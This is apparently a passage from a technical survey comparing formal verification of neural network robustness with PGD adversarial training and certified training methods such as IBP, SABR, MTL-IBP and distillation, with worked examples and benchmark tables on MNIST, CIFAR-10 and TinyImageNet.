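Attack tests sometimes come close to measuring a network's true robust accuracy. For one MNIST network trained for provable robustness, accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96% and the verified lower bound is 93.32%, so the true value lies within a 0.64-point range.

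## Formal verification of networks trained by search

Given enough time, a complete verifier either finds a violation in the ball around an input or proves that the ball contains none. On networks trained with PGD, such verifiers have often proved robustness for far fewer inputs than withstood the attack tests.

### What a complete verifier decides

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the most widely used verifiers. The user gives Marabou a network, limits on the input, and the opposite of the requirement, such as "some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one". Marabou then looks for an input within those limits that violates the requirement. Any such input is a counterexample, and if Marabou shows that none exists, the requirement holds throughout the ball.

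Each ReLU unit is either active and passes its input through unchanged, or inactive and outputs zero. Once we fix the state of every ReLU, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly find its lowest score.

Take the bent score from the earlier worked example and add 0.15 to it everywhere:

s = x1 − 2·x2 + 5·max(0, x2 − 0.25) + 0.15

With x1 between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3, the lowest score that PGD finds is 0.07, and the interval bound is −0.05. Neither number settles whether the score can become negative. A verifier can split the problem in two:

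- **Inactive (x2 ≤ 0.25):** the score is x1 − 2·x2 + 0.15, which is at least 0.05.
- **Active (x2 ≥ 0.25):** the score is x1 + 3·x2 − 1.10, which is also at least 0.05.

The two cases cover the whole cube, so the class cannot change.

Verifiers are designed to avoid such splits where possible. A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign throughout the ball needs only one case. For the others, a verifier can replace the ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. The lower line can be a·z, where z is the ReLU's input and a is any slope between 0 and 1, because max(0, z) is always at least a·z. In the example, a = 0.4 gives s ≥ x1 − 0.35, and so s ≥ 0.05, without any split.

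The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes automatically. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual procedure. The verifier runs a PGD search first, because a counterexample ends verification immediately. It then computes bounds for the whole region and starts splitting only if the bounds are inconclusive.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

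A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n cases, which is about a billion for 30 ReLUs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that no method is likely to avoid this growth on every network, because a network can encode 3-SAT. This is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of the form "A or B or C".

With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not A" is 1 − A, and a clause is

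1 − max(0, 1 − (A + B + C))

For each clause in a 3-SAT formula, the network computes a value that is 1 if at least one of the clause's three literals is true and 0 if none is. The network's output is the sum of these values, which equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true. A fast way to decide whether the output can reach that number would therefore also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

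The inputs of a network can also lie between 0 and 1, so the encoding needs a check that rules out such values. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that the check in the original proof accepts every value from 0 to 1. They replaced it with

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. (Katz and colleagues repaired the check in a later version too.) Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one layer and one output.

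The other half of the proof uses the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs as evidence that a violation exists, since linear programming can check any given pattern in polynomial time. The number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs but does not depend on the number of inputs, so the whole problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded.

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, but many practical cases are easier than the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, even though 300 ReLUs have 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) possible on-off combinations. As *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* explains, their method delays splitting a ReLU into its active and inactive cases for as long as possible.

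### Timeouts and rounding

A proof may have to cover a huge number of cases, so verifiers run under a time limit. A timeout means the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample. If a verifier proves that 46% of inputs are robust and leaves 30% undecided, the true share of robust inputs lies between 46% and 76%.

Whether a property is verified depends on the time limit, the hardware and the verifier as well as on the network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN came first. Marabou, which came second overall in 2023, was not among the 13 tools listed. The competition gives 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, no points for a timeout, and −150 for a wrong answer. The time limits for one set of problems may total up to six hours, which is an average of 3.6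 minutes per image for a set of 100 images.

Whether a proof holds for a deployed network also depends on how the computer rounds numbers. Many verifiers model networks using exact real numbers, while deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes networks with hidden behaviour that appears only in certain computing environments. One had 98.11% accuracy at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another. State-of-the-art verifiers did not cover all the ways such networks can run. These networks were designed to exploit rounding, so the result does not show how often rounding invalidates a proof for an ordinary network.

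The 2026 competition tightened its rules on rounding. A tool still gets its points for a counterexample that meets the output conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but the organisers no longer use that counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

### Training for a Lipschitz constraint, proving standard robustness

Casadio and colleagues used Marabou to compare networks trained for different requirements. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST and a set of German traffic signs, reduced to ten classes and converted to 48 × 48 greyscale images. Each network had one hidden layer of 30 ReLUs, a size chosen to keep verification feasible. The final layer clamped each of the ten scores between −100 and 100.

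Training used PGD and the DL2 loss, with ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm, δ = 10 for standard robustness and L = 10 for the Lipschitz constraint. Another network was trained for "strong classification robustness", which requires the correct class to score at least 0.52. The table gives the percentage of 200 test images per dataset for which the property was verified.

| Requirement verified | Dataset | Ordinary training | Strong classification | Standard | Lipschitz |
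|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Fashion-MNIST | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Classification | Traffic signs | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Standard, δ = 10 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| Standard, δ = 10 | Traffic signs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |
| Lipschitz, L = 10 | Both | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Training for the Lipschitz constraint made standard robustness provable on nearly every image, and worked better than training for standard robustness itself. Casadio and colleagues conclude that it is best to train for the Lipschitz constraint, which is the stronger property, even when the goal is to verify standard robustness.

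Training with a stronger constraint than the one to be verified could help, because PGD training satisfies a constraint only approximately and the search misses some violations. The loss for the stronger constraint continues to change the network after it meets the weaker one, which leaves a margin for the violations that the search misses. The margin also makes verification easier, because loose bounds may then be enough for a proof.

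In this experiment, the margin comes mostly from choosing δ = 10, which makes the standard constraint ten times looser than the Lipschitz one. A network trained for the Lipschitz constraint could miss its target by a factor of nearly ten at the edge of the cube and still pass the standard test. Training for standard robustness with δ = 1 and verifying at δ = 10 might work just as well. Trying this would show whether the Lipschitz form matters.

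A change of 10 can also change many labels. All the Fashion-MNIST images passed the standard test on the Lipschitz-trained network, but only 34% had a provably stable class.

The strong classification constraint barely improved ordinary classification robustness, although it is supposed to be the stronger constraint. It is stronger only if the outputs are probabilities, because a class with probability above one half must then be the top class. These networks output clamped scores, so the correct class can score 0.52 while another scores 50.

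No network satisfied the Lipschitz constraint on any image. For the Lipschitz-trained networks, the proofs of standard robustness limit the size of the violation at the edge of the cube. There, the output changes by at most 10 for an input change of 0.1, so the ratio is at most 100, while the constraint allows at most 10. Closer to the centre, the ratio could be higher.

The zeros may also come partly from how the researchers wrote the query. Solvers based on linear programming usually work with "at least" rather than "more than". At x′ = x, the output change and the input change are both zero, so a query for points where the output change is at least L times the input change would return x itself as a counterexample, even for a network whose output never changes. Adding a small margin to the inequality avoids the problem.

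The attack tests, on versions with 100 hidden units, give some reason to suspect this. In those tests, the Fashion-MNIST network trained for the Lipschitz constraint resisted Lipschitz attacks, but PGD may have missed the violations. Casadio and colleagues describe Lipschitz robustness as not yet feasible for solvers such as Marabou.

The table also has no column for timeouts. Percentages of 200 images are multiples of 0.5, so at least the 65.8% entry must have a different denominator. Leaving out undecided images would explain it.

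### A loss that keeps its slope

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, propose a translation from logic to loss that, unlike DL2's, does not go flat once a constraint is met. In Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), the comparison a ≤ b becomes a − b, with no cut-off at zero. A negative value means that the comparison holds, and a more negative value means that it holds by more. "And" becomes a smooth version of the maximum:

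a and b = (1/p) · log(e^(p·a) + e^(p·b))

As p grows, this approaches the larger of a and b, which is the value for the less satisfied condition. For finite p, both conditions always contribute to the gradient, and the less satisfied one contributes more. "Or" is a smooth minimum of the same kind.

For classification robustness, the formula requires the correct class c to score at least as high as every class i, including c itself:

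loss = (1/p) · log(sum over all i of e^(p·(yᵢ − y_c)))

Suppose there are three classes, and the correct one scores 1 and 2 higher than the others. With p = 5, the loss is about 0.00135, and its slope with respect to the second-highest score is about 0.0067. DL2's loss and slope are exactly zero. PGD steps use only the signs of the gradient, so even a slope of about 0.0067 can guide the search towards a violation.

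This loss equals cross-entropy when p = 1, while p = 5 multiplies the scores by five, takes their cross-entropy and divides the result by five. For this requirement, QLL training is therefore very close to the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues with an extra loss term for clean images. Flinkow and colleagues compare QLL with other logics and with ordinary training, but not with PGD training on cross-entropy. Translating a requirement from logic into a loss is more useful when the requirement has no standard loss.

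### Attack tests and proofs on the same networks

Flinkow and colleagues trained small MNIST networks for classification robustness at ε = 0.2. They measured constraint security with AutoPGD, once with the loss used in training and once with the QLL loss. They then ran Marabou on a random subset of the test images, allowing 30 seconds per image.

The Gödel loss is based on a fuzzy logic with truth values from 0 to 1, in which "and" takes the minimum and a comparison that holds has the value 1. The STL loss is based on signal temporal logic. Like QLL, this loss has no cut-off at zero, but it combines conditions differently. The table gives percentages averaged over five random seeds.

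| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Security, attack with training loss | Security, attack with QLL loss | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| STL | 97.7 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

The Gödel networks appear by far the most robust under the usual attack test, but Marabou could not prove them robust on any image. It found counterexamples for nearly all the images. Timeouts account for few of the failures, because only 0.4% of the images were undecided.

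The attack was at fault because Gödel's loss is flat wherever the constraint holds, which leaves the search almost no gradient to follow. Constraint security was 94.7% under this attack, only slightly below the 95.3% measured under random noise. It fell to 0.3% when the same networks faced an attack that used the QLL loss. Training had the same weakness because it relied on the same search. A tester could have discovered the problem without a verifier by switching to a better loss.

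For the QLL networks, the constraint is proved for 46.0% of images, undecided for 30.0%, and refuted by a counterexample for 24.0%. The attack succeeded on about 32% of the full test set. If the verified subset is typical, the constraint fails on roughly 8 of the 30 percentage points of undecided images, and it holds on between 46% and 68% of all images.

The proofs are much easier when the allowed perturbation is smaller. At ε = 0.1, Marabou proved the same QLL networks robust on 88.2% of images and left only 0.8% undecided.

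One MNIST test required only that the correct class's score stay above a fixed limit. The formula contained no "and" or "or", so QLL and STL had identical losses, and both reached 93.4% verified satisfaction, compared with 24.2% for DL2. Removing the cut-off at zero was therefore enough to produce the gain here. It was not enough for classification robustness, where STL had no verified images, so the way a logic combines conditions seems to matter too.

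On Fashion-MNIST, another constraint forbade any clothing item from scoring below a footwear class, and the reverse. With p = 1, QLL reached 97.4% verified satisfaction at ε = 0.1, compared with 31.0% for DL2, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.4% compared with 86.9%. On dice photographs, where one constraint forbade the network from predicting two opposite faces at once, the best version of QLL was only narrowly ahead of the best version of STL, at 82.9% compared with 82.4%.

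### Seeds, network size and stated limits

The 46.0% average varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points over the five seeds. The standard deviation of the undecided share was 28.8 points, while constraint security varied by only 4.0 points. Networks that look equally robust under attack can therefore differ greatly in how many proofs a verifier completes in 30 seconds. DL2's average of 10.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.6 points, is consistent with one run near 50% and four near zero.

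The networks are very small, with two convolutional layers of four and eight channels followed by two fully connected layers. Even so, verification took 8 days and 19 hours of computing time across all the experiments, compared with 3 days and 17 hours for training.

Flinkow and colleagues call their experiments "purely demonstrative" and say the experiments do not reflect real applications. They have no theorem linking a low QLL loss to satisfying the constraint, so a verifier must still check each network. They could not fully separate the effect of removing the cut-off from the effect of the smooth maximum, and they did not tune the settings for each logic.

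Larger networks are much harder to verify. According to *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), PGD-trained networks often do well with complete verifiers, but incomplete verifiers, whose bounds may be too loose, fail to certify some of the same inputs. A complete verifier can help only if it finishes in time, and De Palma's complete verifier produced no proofs for a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network.

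### Counterexamples from the verifier

A verifier can also take part in training. Li and colleagues describe this method, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), for controllers:

1. Train the network on the current data.
2. Search for inputs that violate the requirement.
3. Add any counterexamples to the training data and train again.
4. Stop when the verifier proves the requirement.

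The loop resembles adversarial training, but a complete verifier can find violations that PGD steps over, such as the one at the bend in the earlier example. The verifier can also prove that no violations remain.

Running the verifier on every training example would take too long. At 30 seconds each, one pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images could take 500 hours. PGD can find most of the counterexamples, so the verifier is needed only for inputs where PGD finds none. If the verifier times out, it returns no counterexample to train on, and fixing one counterexample may create another elsewhere, so alternating between training and verification may never produce a proof.

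Splitting the input region into smaller boxes works better for verifying controllers with few inputs than for image classifiers. α,β-CROWN can split a controller's input region into tens of thousands of boxes and compute bounds for them in parallel on a GPU. Halving a box along each of two inputs gives four boxes, but halving it along all 784 pixels of an MNIST image would give 2^784. By default, Marabou's parallel mode splits input ranges only for networks with at most ten inputs.

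Li and colleagues report that CEGIS also typically needs a specially designed starting point, and that the finished network may still be hard to verify because training on individual counterexamples does not directly tighten the verifier's bounds. For a simulated quadrotor moving in two dimensions, a model produced by certified training, which includes those bounds in the loss, was five times faster to verify than one produced by CEGIS.

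## Comparison with training on certified bounds

Most current methods of certified training use the very loose bounds of interval bound propagation (IBP), and the best of them also run a PGD search. The networks they produce are much easier to verify than PGD-trained ones but have lower clean accuracy. The gap ranges from less than one percentage point on MNIST to more than twenty on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255.

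### Intervals through a linear layer and a ReLU

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe each of IBP's ranges by its centre μ and radius r. A linear layer with weights W and biases b changes them as follows:

new μ = W·μ + b

new r = |W|·r

The radius depends on the absolute values of the weights, because a negative weight flips a range without narrowing it. A ReLU acts on each end of the range separately.

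Take the input (0.5, 0.2) with ε = 0.1, and a network with two hidden units:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 0.6)

The correct class leads the only other class by m = 2·h1 − h2.

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 − x2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| x1 + x2 − 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 to 0.30 |
| h1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| h2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.30 |
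| Lead m | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.10 to 1.00 |

The true lowest lead is 0.10, at the corner (0.4, 0.3), so the network is robust here but IBP cannot prove it. The bound of −0.10 is too low because it combines h1 = 0.10, which requires x1 = 0.4, with h2 = 0.30, which requires x1 = 0.6.

To turn the bounds into a loss, training puts the lowest possible leads into the cross-entropy. If mᵢ is the lower bound on the correct class's lead over wrong class i, the loss is

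log(1 + sum over wrong classes i of e^(−mᵢ))

In the example this is 0.744, compared with 0.644 at the worst input. The bounds consist of sums, products, absolute values and maxima, so training can update the weights by differentiating through them, as with any other layer. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) counts the work per batch as two ordinary training passes, one for each end of the ranges.

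Early in training, the bounds can grow rapidly from layer to layer. Mao and colleagues therefore start from specially scaled weights and raise ε gradually from zero. On CIFAR-10, this increase takes 80 of 160 epochs for a final ε of 2/255 and 120 of 240 epochs for 8/255.

### Why loose bounds restrict a network

Suppose training can change the weight on h2, so that the lead is 2·h1 − w·h2, with w = 1 at the start. The true lowest lead is 0.2 − 0.1·w, but the IBP bound is 0.2 − 0.3·w. The bound loss therefore pushes w down about three times as strongly as the exact worst-case loss would. IBP can't certify the input until w falls below 2/3, even though the network was robust at that input from the start. If h2 helps classify other images, this unnecessary reduction in w lowers the network's accuracy.

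IBP bounds get looser with depth. Consider a layer that maps (x1, x2) to ((x1 + x2)/√2, (x1 − x2)/√2). Applying it twice gives back the original point, but each application multiplies the IBP radius by √2. The IBP range is therefore twice as wide as the true range after two such layers, and 32 times as wide after ten. IBP bounds stay tight only if the network avoids cancellations of this kind, which limits the functions it can represent.

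Mao and colleagues measure the restriction by propagation tightness, which is the radius of the best possible bound divided by the IBP radius. They compute it on a local linear approximation of the network. For the two layers above, it is 1/2. At the smaller perturbation budgets on MNIST and CIFAR-10, methods with lower tightness always had higher certified accuracy, and the most accurate methods had tightness close to zero. At the larger budgets this pattern did not hold, and networks with similar tightness differed widely in certified accuracy.

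### Why tighter bounds can train worse

Tighter bounds don't reliably improve certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP replaces part of the interval calculation with the linear ReLU bounds that verifiers use. In Mao and colleagues' tests, it raised certified accuracy from 55.99% to 57.11% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and from 19.82% to 22.14% on TinyImageNet, but lowered it from 35.28% to 32.59% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

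One explanation from earlier work is that the loss becomes less smooth, and can even jump, when bounds are tighter. Suppose a network with one ReLU unit has the score max(0, z) − z, which is never negative. A common rule sets the lower line under the ReLU to z if the range of z extends further above zero than below it, and to 0 otherwise. When the range is −0.201 to 0.199, the rule gives 0 and the lower bound on the score is −0.199. If a tiny weight update shifts the range to −0.199 to 0.201, the rule gives z and the bound jumps to 0. The same update moves the IBP bound only from −0.199 to −0.201.

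Jumps in the certified bound as the weights change do not matter when verifying a network, because its weights are fixed. They matter in training because it updates the weights using the gradient of the bound, which does not reflect the jumps.

### SABR: bounds on a small box

SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies IBP to only part of the ball. It runs PGD to find an adversarial example, then computes bounds over a box of radius λ·ε around it. If the example is near the edge of the ball, SABR first moves the centre of the box inwards so that the whole box fits inside the ball.

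In the example, PGD finds the corner (0.4, 0.3). With λ = 0.5, the box has centre (0.45, 0.25) and radius 0.05, and the IBP bound on the lead is 0. The loss is 0.693, between 0.644 for the PGD attack and 0.744 for full IBP. λ = 0 gives ordinary PGD training and λ = 1 gives IBP training.

SABR computes bounds only over a small box, which it places using PGD. If PGD misses the part of the perturbation ball where the loss is highest, the box may miss it too, so SABR's loss is not always an upper bound on the worst-case loss. A low training loss therefore does not prove that the network is robust, and a complete verifier has to check the finished network over the full ball.

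The best λ depends strongly on the perturbation budget. Mao and colleagues used λ = 0.7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At 2/255, they trained with a wider ball of radius 3/255 and λ = 0.1, which gave a box of radius 0.3/255. They also shrank the ranges after every ReLU by a fifth.

### MTL-IBP: a weighted mix of two losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, keep the search and the bounds separate. Their MTL-IBP loss is

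(1 − α) · (loss at the adversarial example) + α · (IBP loss over the whole ball)

In the example, α = 0.5 gives 0.694, almost the same as SABR. A related method, CC-IBP, mixes the leads before computing the loss and gives 0.693.

De Palma and colleagues call a loss expressive if one parameter moves it continuously from the attack loss up to the bound loss. SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP all have this property, and they argue that it matters more than the exact formula. They do not aim to estimate the worst-case loss as closely as possible, since closer estimates did not always give a better balance of accuracy and certified robustness in their experiments.

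The IBP term makes the network verifiable, while the PGD term preserves accuracy and resistance to attacks. In Mao and colleagues' tuned versions, α is 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 0.01 at 2/255. Even a 1% weight on the IBP term can matter, because a network trained without regard to its bounds can have a very large IBP loss.

The search can also be weak. Mao and colleagues found that MTL-IBP did best with one search step in every setting except CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and that more steps lowered certified accuracy. The IBP term probably protects one-step training from catastrophic overfitting, because it penalises curved loss on which a single step fails. At 2/255, they ran the attack over twice the test budget, which shifts the emphasis further towards the PGD term.

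### Learning from a PGD-trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 combine PGD training with distillation. They train a network with PGD, then use it as a fixed teacher for a certifiable student with the same architecture.

De Palma's CC-Dist compares the student's features, the values that enter the final layer, with the teacher's. It mixes each student feature at an adversarial example with its lower IBP bound and, separately, with its upper bound, using the same α as the classification loss. For each feature, it takes the larger of the squared distances from the two mixtures to the teacher's feature on the unaltered image. The sum over features is the distillation loss, which is added to the CC-IBP loss. PGD is used to train the teacher and to generate the student's adversarial examples for both parts of the loss.

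Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT, from June 2026, leaves the bounds out of the distillation. It takes the MTL-IBP loss and replaces the true label in the attack term with the teacher's probabilities on the unaltered image:

(1 − α) · KL(teacher at x ‖ student at x′) + α · IBP loss

The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to each class score is the student's probability minus the teacher's, so the loss is lowest when the two match. If the teacher gives one class a probability of 0.6 and another 0.2, the student's score for the first class should exceed its score for the second by log(0.6 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.1. With ordinary cross-entropy, a larger lead for the correct class always lowers the loss. A finite target may suit IBP training better, because larger score differences usually need larger weights, which widen the bounds.

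Searching for adversarial examples against the student matters more than the teacher's robustness. At 2/255, when Melis and colleagues removed the IBP term and matched the student to the teacher only on unaltered images, the student's accuracy under AutoAttack was 30.72%, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. Matching on adversarial examples instead gave 73.62%. In the full method at 8/255, replacing the PGD-trained teacher with an ordinarily trained one lowered certified accuracy by only half a percentage point. De Palma, by contrast, reports that a robust teacher is essential for CC-Dist.

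The two papers also report different results for CC-Dist. Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT beats it by up to 5.4 points of certified accuracy in the same set-up. In that comparison, CC-Dist reached 59.80% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but De Palma reports 64.60%, with 81.55% clean accuracy. Melis and colleagues ran CC-Dist with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT and with a different teacher from De Palma's. Compared with De Palma's result, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is half a point higher and its clean accuracy is 2.3 points lower.

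### Accuracy and cost on the same network

Mao and colleagues built a common library, CTBench, because earlier papers had compared methods using different schedules, verifiers and amounts of tuning. They also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. The table shows their results for a seven-layer convolutional network, alongside AD-CERT's results from the same library and architecture. TinyImageNet is a set of 64 × 64 pixel images in 200 classes, tested here at 1/255. Accuracy is in per cent and time in hours.

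| Dataset, ε | Method | Clean | Under attack | Certified | Training | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 | 7.8 | – |
| | IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 | 3.3 | 36 |
| | SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 | 6.7 | 44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 10.0 | 75 |
| | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 | 7.4 | 73 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71 | 35.93 | about 0 | 17.8 | – |
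| | IBP | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 | 3.1 | 5 |
| | SABR | 52.71 | 36.11 | 35.34 | 11.4 | 18 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 | 6.1 | 16 |
| | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 | 4.4 | 10 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 46.78 | 33.16 | about 0 | 28 | – |
| | IBP | 26.77 | 19.84 | 19.82 | 19 | 1.4 |
| | SABR | 30.58 | 21.16 | 20.96 | 31 | 5 |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97 | 28.49 | 27.73 | 42 | 1.4 |
| | AD-CERT | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 | 25 | 43 |

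The zeros for PGD come from only ten images per setting. Mao and colleagues spent up to 1,000 seconds on each image and proved none of them robust, which is compatible with a true provable rate of up to about 26%. De Palma's earlier test of 500 images confirms the zero result at 8/255, but at 2/255 some PGD-trained networks may be a little easier to verify than the table suggests.

PGD's 35.93% accuracy under attack at 8/255 is also too low to represent the method fairly, because that network trained for 240 epochs, long enough for robust overfitting. The low figure makes certified training look equally robust. Melis and colleagues trained the same architecture with PGD for 30 epochs and got 42.55% accuracy under AutoAttack and 76.14% on clean images. Compared with their network, the certified networks are about six points less accurate under attack and at least 21 points less accurate on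 clean images.

Certified training doesn't have to take longer than PGD training. MTL-IBP trained almost three times faster than PGD at 8/255 because it used a much shorter search. For a search with K steps in total, including restarts, SABR and MTL-IBP need K + 2 passes per batch, one more than PGD, and AD-CERT adds a forward pass through the teacher. By these counts, PGD with the listed attacks of 8 and 10 steps and three restarts should take 12.5 and 15.5 times as long as IBP on CIFAR-10, but it took 2.3 and 5.8 times as long.

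AD-CERT's hours were measured on a different type of GPU and don't include training the teacher, so they aren't comparable with the others. Hardware also differs across datasets and budgets.

At 2/255, most of the computation goes into certification, which took 75 hours for MTL-IBP, or 27 seconds per test image on average. The MTL-IBP result depends on a complete verifier, because IBP alone certifies only 0.62% of images for that network, compared with 12.12% for SABR and 54.22% for the IBP-trained network. The SABR and MTL-IBP networks can still be verified because few of their ReLUs can change state within the perturbation ball, which leaves fewer cases for the verifier to check. Between 1.5% and 3.4% of ReLUs can change state for MTL-IBP, compared with about 1% for IBP.

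### Retuning and the ranking

Reporting one result per method hides the choice of tradeoff between clean and certified accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) argues that papers should instead compare Pareto fronts, the sets of results in which neither accuracy can rise unless the other falls. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos ran 300 automated tuning trials for each method on each benchmark, ranked the trials using bounds that take little compute, and ran a complete verifier only on the most promising networks.

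The next table shows clean and certified accuracy from Mao and colleagues' benchmark and from one retuned configuration that Kaulen and colleagues chose to compare with it.

| Dataset, ε | Method | Before retuning (%) | After retuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
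| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| | SABR | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

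Retuning changes the ranking. MTL-IBP no longer leads SABR at 2/255, and on TinyImageNet SABR now has higher clean accuracy while MTL-IBP still has higher certified accuracy. Plain IBP remains far behind both at these small perturbation budgets, so combining bounds with an adversarial search is a real improvement there.

The claim that AD-CERT has the best certified accuracy on every benchmark also fails on TinyImageNet, where retuned MTL-IBP has 2.5 points more certified accuracy and almost the same clean accuracy (39.75% against 40.06%). But the comparison now favours MTL-IBP, which was tuned over 300 trials, while AD-CERT had only light manual tuning. Nobody has yet tuned the distillation methods over as many trials.

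At 8/255, the retuned methods lie within about a point of one another in certified accuracy, and Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as noise, based on repeated runs. They conclude that progress at this budget has stalled for IBP-based training. The images themselves may be part of the reason. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, 52% of the CIFAR-10 test images could not be certified at 8/255 by any of six certified networks, compared with the 8% expected if the networks' failures were independent. A different architecture, with a built-in Lipschitz constant of 1, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy.

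The accuracies in both tables are probably too high, because researchers in this field usually tune on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues also did this to keep their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 tuning on a validation set made from 20% of the training images. The test results were worse in almost every case. If the networks also trained on only the remaining 80%, the smaller training set explains some of that drop.

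Their protocol takes a long time to run. Tuning MTL-IBP took 237 hours on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 1,577 hours on TinyImageNet. Verifying the selected CIFAR-10 networks took another 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, but a limit of 100 seconds gave nearly the same front in 208 hours. They recommend that future methods aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than for a few more proofs under longer time limits.

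### When a certificate is worth the lost accuracy

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the PGD-trained network is 9.5 points more accurate than AD-CERT on clean images and 4 points more accurate under attack. If AutoAttack finds nearly all the errors that an attacker could cause, the PGD-trained network is better no matter how often attacks occur. The certificate is worth having only if real attacks are much stronger than AutoAttack, or if someone needs a proof of robustness.

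If an attacker alters a share q of the inputs and always succeeds against the PGD-trained network, that network's accuracy is (1 − q) · 88.67%, while AD-CERT's is at least (1 − q) · 79.21% + q · 65.08%. The two are equal at q = 0.127. If the attacker alters fewer than about one input in eight, the PGD-trained network makes fewer mistakes even though every attack on it succeeds.

The same calculation gives 19% for TinyImageNet, 39% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (using the 30-epoch PGD network) and 0.6% for MNIST at 0.3. On MNIST, AD-CERT has 98.85% clean and 93.98% certified accuracy, against 99.43% clean accuracy for PGD training, so certified training loses very little clean accuracy. At the other extreme, De Palma and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the best verified accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet was 9.54% at 1/255, while adversarial training had reached 57.70% under attack at 4/255.

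The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary error, certified training is justified at lower attack rates than this calculation gives. A PGD-trained network of this size usually can't be used in a safety case that requires a proof.

Certified accuracy on test images also does not establish whether a new input is safe. A verifier has to run on that input, and this requirement may reverse the choice of training method. For an IBP-trained network, interval bounds take about two forward passes to compute and certify more than half of the CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. For an MTL-IBP-trained network, they certify fewer than one in a hundred, and the complete verifier takes far too long for a system that must answer in milliseconds. Such a check can show only that no change within the budget alters the prediction, not that the prediction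 is correct. The IBP-trained network misclassifies a third of unaltered images.

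## Comparison with Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing

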